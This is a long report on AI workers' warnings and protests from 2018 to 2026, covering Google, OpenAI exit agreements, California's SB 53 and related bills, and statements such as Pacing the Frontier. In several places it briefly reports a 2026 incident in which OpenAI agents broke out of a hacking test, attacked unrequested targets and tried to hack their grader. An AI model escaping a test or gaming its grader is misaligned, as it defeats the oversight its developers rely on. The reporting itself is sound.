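More than 1,400 Google employees had signed a protest letter by 4 December, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The total later passed 4,500, including signatures from outside the company. The letter accused Google of "research censorship", and two engineers resigned, including a director who had been there for 16 years, AI News (2021) reported. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared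 in March and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Bender's slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021), name Mitchell and three other collaborators whom the published version does not name.

### How the four claims have aged

The claim about cost has held up best. Dean had a point about efficiency, and the figure of 284 tonnes was never typical, since most training runs do not include a search through many model designs. But companies have used cheaper computing to build much larger systems, and their spending on data centres has risen sharply. Bender and colleagues also predicted that the expense would shut people out of the research, and universities now release almost none of the notable models.

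Documentation has, if anything, got worse, since several of the largest companies have become more secretive about their models and very few have limited their data to what they can describe. Dean's objection about bias was partly right, because developers have since used human feedback to make openly abusive replies much rarer. Subtler prejudice is harder to measure, as Bender and colleagues warned. They were wrong to fear that even large corporations could not afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changing social attitudes, since the leading companies now release new models several times a year.

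The claim about misdirected research is now outdated. Successors to the models in the paper write working software and prove new theorems, so the effort that went into them was not wasted, however one defines "understanding". But Bender and colleagues were right that many of the tests were poor, and no one can know what the neglected approaches would have produced with the same money.

The parrot comparison was meant for systems that only learn to predict text, but developers now also train models on people's ratings and on whether their answers are correct. A program that finds a valid new proof is probably not stitching phrases together haphazardly. The warning about readers was sound, though. Chatbots still make false statements as fluently as true ones, and people confide in them as Weizenbaum's secretary confided in ELIZA.

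Google dismissed the paper, but its phrase "stochastic parrot" became common. Researchers studied the bias and energy use it had warned about, while companies kept building larger models.

### Why Google gave way only once

Money is probably the main reason. Google could lose Maven without changing any of its products. But Fortune (2020) reported that Google was using a large language model to power parts of its search results by 2020, and search advertising was its main source of income. Following Gebru's advice about model size would have cost far more than losing one contract. This does not prove that Google forced her out to protect its revenue, as some of her supporters believed. Dean pointed out that the company had approved dozens of papers by her and her Google co-authors.

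The Maven letter was also easier to act on. It named a contract with an end date, so Google could comply by letting it expire. Bender and colleagues asked researchers to plan carefully, weigh the costs and consider alternatives to larger models, and a company could claim to be doing all of that while training the next one. The number of protesters mattered too, mainly because of timing. The 4,000 employees signed while Google could still reverse its decision on Maven, whereas Gebru's colleagues were protesting something that had already happened. Publicity explains little of the difference in outcome, since the press covered both disputes heavily.

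The comparison is unfair to Google in some ways. The paper addressed the whole field and contained no demands specific to Google. Gebru's dispute with her managers was also about the review process and the treatment of Black employees, and she had just told colleagues on an internal mailing list to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference, so her departure was not just a response to a warning about language models. Neither warning stopped the activity it concerned. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors after Google withdrew, and the development of large language models also continued.

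The employees' letter of April 2026 is a closer comparison to the 2018 letter. It made an equally definite request to the same chief executive on the same subject, but it failed. It had fewer signatures, about 1,000 by early May. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. Google's competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the treatment of Anthropic showed what might happen to a company that refused.

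Turner had expected a petition to fail. He thought Google could easily replace 100 ordinary engineers but not its most valuable researchers, so he tried to recruit Jeff Dean, by then the company's chief scientist. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave over Google's own deal. Dean left in August. Turner thinks he honoured the pledge by leaving, but admits that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon.

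In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protest. Google signed the new contract about six weeks later.

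## OpenAI's departing staff and the right to warn, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders worried about what advanced AI might do and who would control it. Seven months earlier Sam Altman, later its chief executive, had written to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI made safety part of its stated purpose and hired people who took it seriously, several of whom later decided that the company was not doing enough about it. These critics mostly gave their warnings by leaving, whereas the Google employees who objected to Maven had petitioned their chief executive.

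### The group that founded Anthropic

In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research and a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, left with a handful of colleagues. They founded Anthropic the following year. OpenAI wrote in a friendly farewell notice that, according to those leaving, their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

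Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group that left OpenAI had believed models would keep improving as companies put more computing power into them, but that more computing power was not enough without work on making the models safe. In 2020 the group accused nobody in public and asked OpenAI for nothing, so its departure was barely a warning. OpenAI lost some of the people who had built its GPT-3 model and carried on as before.

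### Five days in November

OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the whole company and had a duty to its mission, not to its investors. On 17 November 2023 the board used this power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal. The directors did not mention any danger from the company's AI.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in Altman's removal, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

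The employees had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had also given them little reason to take the board's side. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said only in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Both accounts could be true, since a board can stop trusting an executive's reports on safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that much of the public saw only an internal corporate story.

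### Three departures and a fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the promised amount would not grow with OpenAI's total. If a company's computing power grew from 100 units to 400, for example, the 20 units it had promised would fall from a fifth of the total to a twentieth.

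People who spoke anonymously to Fortune in May 2024 said that the team did not get even that, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Sutskever left on 14 May and said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike resigned within hours. Three days later he wrote on X that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

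Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". OpenAI then broke up the superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other groups. It continued alignment research, but Leike had wanted it to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, so this report classes his warning as absorbed.

Sutskever's polite farewell is harder to interpret. OpenAI had been making its former employees promise not to criticise it, so nobody outside the company could tell whether such statements were candid.

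### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, a claim on the company's future profits. Employees earned it gradually, and a company normally cannot take back equity that has been earned, or "vested". But OpenAI employees had agreed when they joined that they would lose even their vested equity unless they signed a general release when they left. They did not see the release until they were leaving, and it included a promise never to disparage the company.

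Kokotajlo refused to sign and said publicly that he had given up his equity, which was worth nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on 17 May, the day of Leike's posts. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her finding that people who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement banned former employees for life from criticizing OpenAI, and even admitting that the ban existed violated it.

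Altman responded the next day in a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also said he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely.

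OpenAI never used the clause, but this is a weaker defence than it seems, because the company would have no need to carry out the threat if it had already persuaded people to sign.

Within a week OpenAI told former employees in a letter that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sceptics pointed out that outsiders couldn't check whether everyone had received the letter, since anyone who hadn't would still have been bound to silence. Even so, OpenAI gave way faster and more completely than employers did in most of the earlier cases, though the change cost it almost nothing and affected none of its products.

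Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024 one of its co-founders confirmed that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it was removing them.

### Four principles

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems and had only weak obligations to tell governments. Until governments could oversee the companies properly, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

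1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
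4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

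The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because it mostly protects people who report illegal activity. A worker who reports a chemical company for dumping waste in a river is protected because the dumping is illegal, but in 2024 a company that trained a model it could not control was probably not breaking any law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of suspected violations. That law also does not cover contractors, who do a good deal of the safety testing.

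Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking abilities and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them from being fired.

In 2024, the year of the open letter, anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company was using restrictive agreements to silence potential whistleblowers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. They could do this because financial regulators already had rules against such agreements.

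### The case for keeping quiet

AI companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A competitor or a foreign government could use a leaked training method. A detailed account of how to get weapon instructions from a model would also help anyone who wants the weapon. And people write less frankly about risk in internal memos if they expect the memos to be published.

The letter's signatories accepted much of this, since they agreed to protect trade secrets and to try a confidential process first if a company had an adequate one. California's legislators accepted it too. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets companies black out parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

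None of this justifies a non-disparagement agreement, which would stop a former employee from criticising even the company's public statements. The harder disputes are about who decides what is confidential. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, for leaking. He says he removed anything sensitive from a document about safety and security measures before showing it to three outside researchers, and that the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Such a forecast may matter commercially, but a government would also want to know about it.

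### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it.

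Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The new bill has no shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025), a law firm.

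For employees, the main advance in SB 53 is that some of them can now report a danger that is not illegal.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of the law | In force |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of "critical safety incidents" | Also a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
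| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI workers in general | Also a "substantial and specific danger" to safety, health or national security | Proposed in May 2025 |

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, whereas New York's general law covers a serious danger to even one person. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also criticises SB 53's exception for lawful activity by the federal government. That exception would probably exclude Google employees' concerns about what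 the Pentagon does with their models.

SB 53 is unclear about exactly which employees it protects. LawAI thinks the definition might include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An earlier version covered contractors, but late amendments removed them and cut the maximum penalty for companies from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is only $10,000. The smallest company in the law's top category has annual revenue of $500 million, and the fine would be 0.002 per cent of that. A lawsuit by the employee would be a bigger deterrent, though Luskin found the law vague about what compensation a court could award.

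SB 53 also requires large companies to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. This is close to the second principle in the 2024 letter, but the law does much less to meet the third and fourth. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to the public, so it would not have protected Leike's posts on X.

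### Washington and Brussels

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would remove several of these limits. It would protect reports of a failure to respond properly to a danger from AI, even if the failure is legal, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democrat, Chris Coons, tried to add nearly identical protections, now covering contractors too, to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill the next month over an unrelated issue, the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass the protections.

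Congress could also weaken what California has done. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Sayidali and colleagues note that the House draft includes its own whistleblower protections. In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. New York and Illinois have meanwhile passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

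By contrast, the European Union's AI Act makes some dangerous conduct illegal by requiring companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can rely on ordinary whistleblower law. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of breaches, and from August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to protect the people who make them. The directive also protects their relatives, which SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this matters around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

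### Who has used the new channels

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any employee has made a report under SB 53, because the law exempts such reports from California's public-records rules. The attorney general must start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. Until then, the secrecy that protects whistleblowers also makes it hard to judge whether the law is working. This gap is serious because the state has had no systematic way to check that companies obey SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law under which independent organisations will assess the risks of new models, but the state has until 2028 to designate those organisations.

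One public dispute suggests how much the law leaves out. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53 was already in force, but concerns about children using a product fall well outside its list of catastrophes.

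The events that moved companies and politicians in 2026 came from outside these channels, and publicity was still more effective than they were. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that three senators began negotiating a safety bill largely in response. More than 1,100 AI company employees had already signed a public statement in July.

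### Leaving to build a rival

Many of the people who left OpenAI over safety joined or founded competitors. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Critics object that every new laboratory adds to the race its founders warned about, because it hires researchers, buys chips and gives other laboratories another reason to hurry.

Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work with such models. It also said that other companies would build them anyway, and that a leading company could influence its rivals and the law. Wiener had also recognized in 1949 that somebody else would sell the automatic factory if he refused, but he did not conclude that he should sell it himself.

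Anthropic showed some restraint at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, explaining that Claude was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use.

By June 2026 Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code for Anthropic's systems. The company was also urging an industry-wide pause because AI might soon be able to improve itself without much human help, Fortune (2026) reported. Defenders can argue that such a proposal gets a hearing when it comes from a company this large, but would not if it came from a group of former employees. But the need for a pause also supports the critics, since Anthropic had helped bring those capabilities closer. Nobody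 can know how fast AI would have advanced since 2020 without Anthropic, but it is hard to believe that a company that became one of the leaders made no difference.

Coxon, who had come from OpenAI, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed, publicly agreed that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Coxon also said that there sometimes felt like excessive paranoia at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Altman had reasoned similarly about Google before OpenAI existed.

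## Public statements by AI builders, from extinction risk in 2023 to pacing in 2026

Signing a public statement is much less risky for an employee than resigning in protest, which may mean losing a job and a fortune. Between 2023 and 2026, thousands of people, many of them AI builders, signed such statements. Four statements drew the most attention. The latest, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the frontier companies.

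| Date | What the signatories asked for | Did the heads of leading AI companies sign? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | All laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months | Not those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| May 2023 | The world to treat extinction from AI as a priority | Yes, all three |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | None of the three |
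| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Anthropic's did, with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

The heads of these companies signed only when a statement did not require them to stop anything.

### Three prizewinners

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on deep learning. All three had signed the mild open letter of 2015. By the summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and LeCun was publicly disputing that warning.

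Hinton's change of mind was smaller than it looked. In a conversation reported in The New Yorker in 2015, he told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He also remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". But he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, so he could leave the problem to other people.

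On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He was worried about faked pictures and text, lost jobs and autonomous weapons, and he had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people.

Geoffrey Hinton had long assumed that artificial neural networks would improve as they became more like the brain. He now suspected that the networks already had a better way of learning than the brain, for two reasons. GPT-4 contained far more factual knowledge than any person has, even though the largest language models had only about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. Thousands of copies of one model can also each learn something different and share it by combining the changes to their connections,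 whereas people have to explain things to each other.

The first reason is weak, because GPT-4 was trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes and may have learned slowly from it. The second is much better, because companies already trained models by dividing the data among thousands of chips and merging the results.

Hinton did not sign the March letter, and thought a halt was unrealistic because others would carry on. He asked companies to devote far more resources to safety, and later suggested about a third of their computing power, compared with the fifth OpenAI had promised its superalignment team.

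Bengio changed his mind more completely. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, he said it was good that a few people studied such dangers, but that the disaster scenarios were not realistic given any science he could foresee. He reconsidered in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and by the summer of 2023 he thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away. He said he had known the arguments for years, from his students and a book by Stuart Russell, but that they were easy to put aside because researchers want to feel good about their work.

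LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, hardly changed his view. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had written in Scientific American that people who feared an AI takeover were confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. In 2023 he told the BBC that the fear was "preposterously ridiculous". The three men disagreed even though they had worked on the same methods for decades and were looking at the same models, so knowing how deep learning works was evidently not enough to settle the question.

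### Six months, and one sentence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, published the call for a pause on 22 March 2023. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others signed it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit.

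No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not give the letter as the reason. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk had registered a new AI company, later called xAI, in the same month as the letter.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors objected to the letter for a different reason. It cited their paper on large language models, but they thought the letter distracted readers from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and using people's data without permission.

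A more recent critic, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. In his view, studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

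That argument is good for laboratory research but less convincing for the signatories' other plans for the six months, because people could write rules and find auditors without having dangerous models to examine. The leading American companies were still looking for such auditors in December 2026.

The second statement came on 30 May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. It was a single sentence calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It did not specify how likely extinction was, how AI might cause it or what anyone should do. This brevity helped the organisers collect signatures, and it also meant that signatories made no specific promise they could later be shown to have broken.

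### LeCun's case against alarm

LeCun had several arguments, and they do not stand or fall together.

Yann LeCun thought that machines would have no wish to take over. He argued that people compete for status because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers need not build that drive into a computer. In a 2019 online debate, Stuart Russell had already answered that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun replied that the reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. He added that a designer would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

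But greed alone may lead a designer to run a dangerous system. In *Facing AI extinction* Krueger pointed out that many people might run a system with a 99 per cent chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Designers may also fail to notice what goal they have given a machine. According to Amodei, during the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Some of the best-paid engineers in the world had failed to specify what they wanted, though the agents did little damage and showed no sign of trying to rule anyone.

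LeCun's second argument was that language models were a dead end. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes in total. The largest models of 2024 had learned from about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text, about one-fiftieth as much. He concluded that a machine would never learn to plan or to understand the physical world from text alone. Counting bytes is a crude way to measure what someone can learn, because most of what the eye takes in is repetitive. Successors to those models now plan and carry out long software tasks, so he was wrong about planning, though he may yet be right about the physical world.

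He also expected progress to be gradual. He thought engineers would make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by building it, watching it fail and improving it, and would use well-behaved systems to guard against bad ones. Bengio answered that attackers sometimes have a lasting advantage. For example, someone who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to protect everyone.

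In his last argument, made in October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave control of AI to a few companies. He was particularly worried about restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. His employer, Meta, also had an interest in the outcome, because it was giving such models away and stood to lose from restrictions. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on alternatives to language models.

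In June 2023 LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did beforehand. That share fell by three percentage points, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

### What governments did in 2023

The first official reaction in Washington came from the White House press secretary, who, according to *Facing AI extinction*, laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill literally everyone.

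In July 2023 seven companies promised President Biden that they would let outside experts test their models before release. In October Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The next month Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where Good had once worked. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged there that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models.

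None of this paused AI development. Governments were now treating the danger as serious, which was roughly the aim of the one-sentence statement, but the statement probably had only a small part in that. Biden's staff had already met the heads of the companies in early May, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met three of them six days before the statement appeared. ChatGPT had alarmed officials and researchers at the same time. The priority did not last in Washington, where President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

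### A ban, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Hinton, who had thought a six-month delay unrealistic in 2023, was now asking for something much harder to get. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

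The signatories meant systems that would outperform people at essentially every mental task. They did not explain how a company could tell in advance that its next model would be such a system, so even a sympathetic government would have had to devise the rule itself. No government adopted a ban. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sanders was responding to a year of alarming news, and it is hard to tell whether the statement influenced him.

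### July 2026: 1,171 employees

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total later reached 1,171. Besides Amodei, the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, his counterpart at Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety in 2024, signed as an employee of Anthropic.

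The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. This is a version of Good's intelligence explosion, described by people who were building the machines he had imagined. They thought the world might need more time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

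In an invented example, two companies must each decide whether to spend three months testing a new model before using it to build the next one. If both test, each earns $8 billion. If neither does, accidents drive customers away and each earns $5 billion. If only one tests, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $10 billion. Whatever the rival does, a company earns more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and each earns $5 billion instead of $8 billion.

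An agreement would solve this if each company could check that the other was keeping to it. The signatories therefore asked for "technical and governance tools". They gave no examples, but inspectors would need a way to tell, for instance, whether a data centre was training a new model or only answering customers' questions.

They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan points out, but some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the arrangements without waiting for the government.

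The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day of the statement, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

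In 2018, Google employees asked the company to give up a contract it wanted to keep. The employees who signed in 2026 asked the government for something that two of their employers also wanted, so signing was safer and the result was a weaker test of their courage.

The US government has not provided what they asked for. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal, and an international effort without China would leave out the main competitor. The White House did agree with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but a hotline does not slow AI development. The companies were quicker to take up the statement's language, and by September their chief executives were all talking about "pacing".

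### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his first essay on the subject on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that he had changed his mind since the summer because AI was now helping to build its successors and speeding up progress across the industry, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that a more capable group might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

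He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety work and report incidents. Some banks already have government supervisors working among their staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

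Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second had a limit, because Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If American companies led Chinese ones by nine months, for example, they could slow down by at most nine months in total. This is one reason Anthropic also wanted the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at lunchtime and said OpenAI would also give evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis added his support in the evening, though he thought the details needed work. The four men's agreement had not yet slowed AI development.

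That night David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, usually to keep competitors out. A few days later, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

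His dare was harder to accept than it sounds, because American law lets a company delay its own product but generally forbids rivals to agree to delay theirs. Amodei had written in his essay that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### An accord with deadlines

On 29 September Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks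 to Trump's leadership.

On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord might have helped if an outside auditor had seen those warnings, but it would not have forced the executives to act on them.

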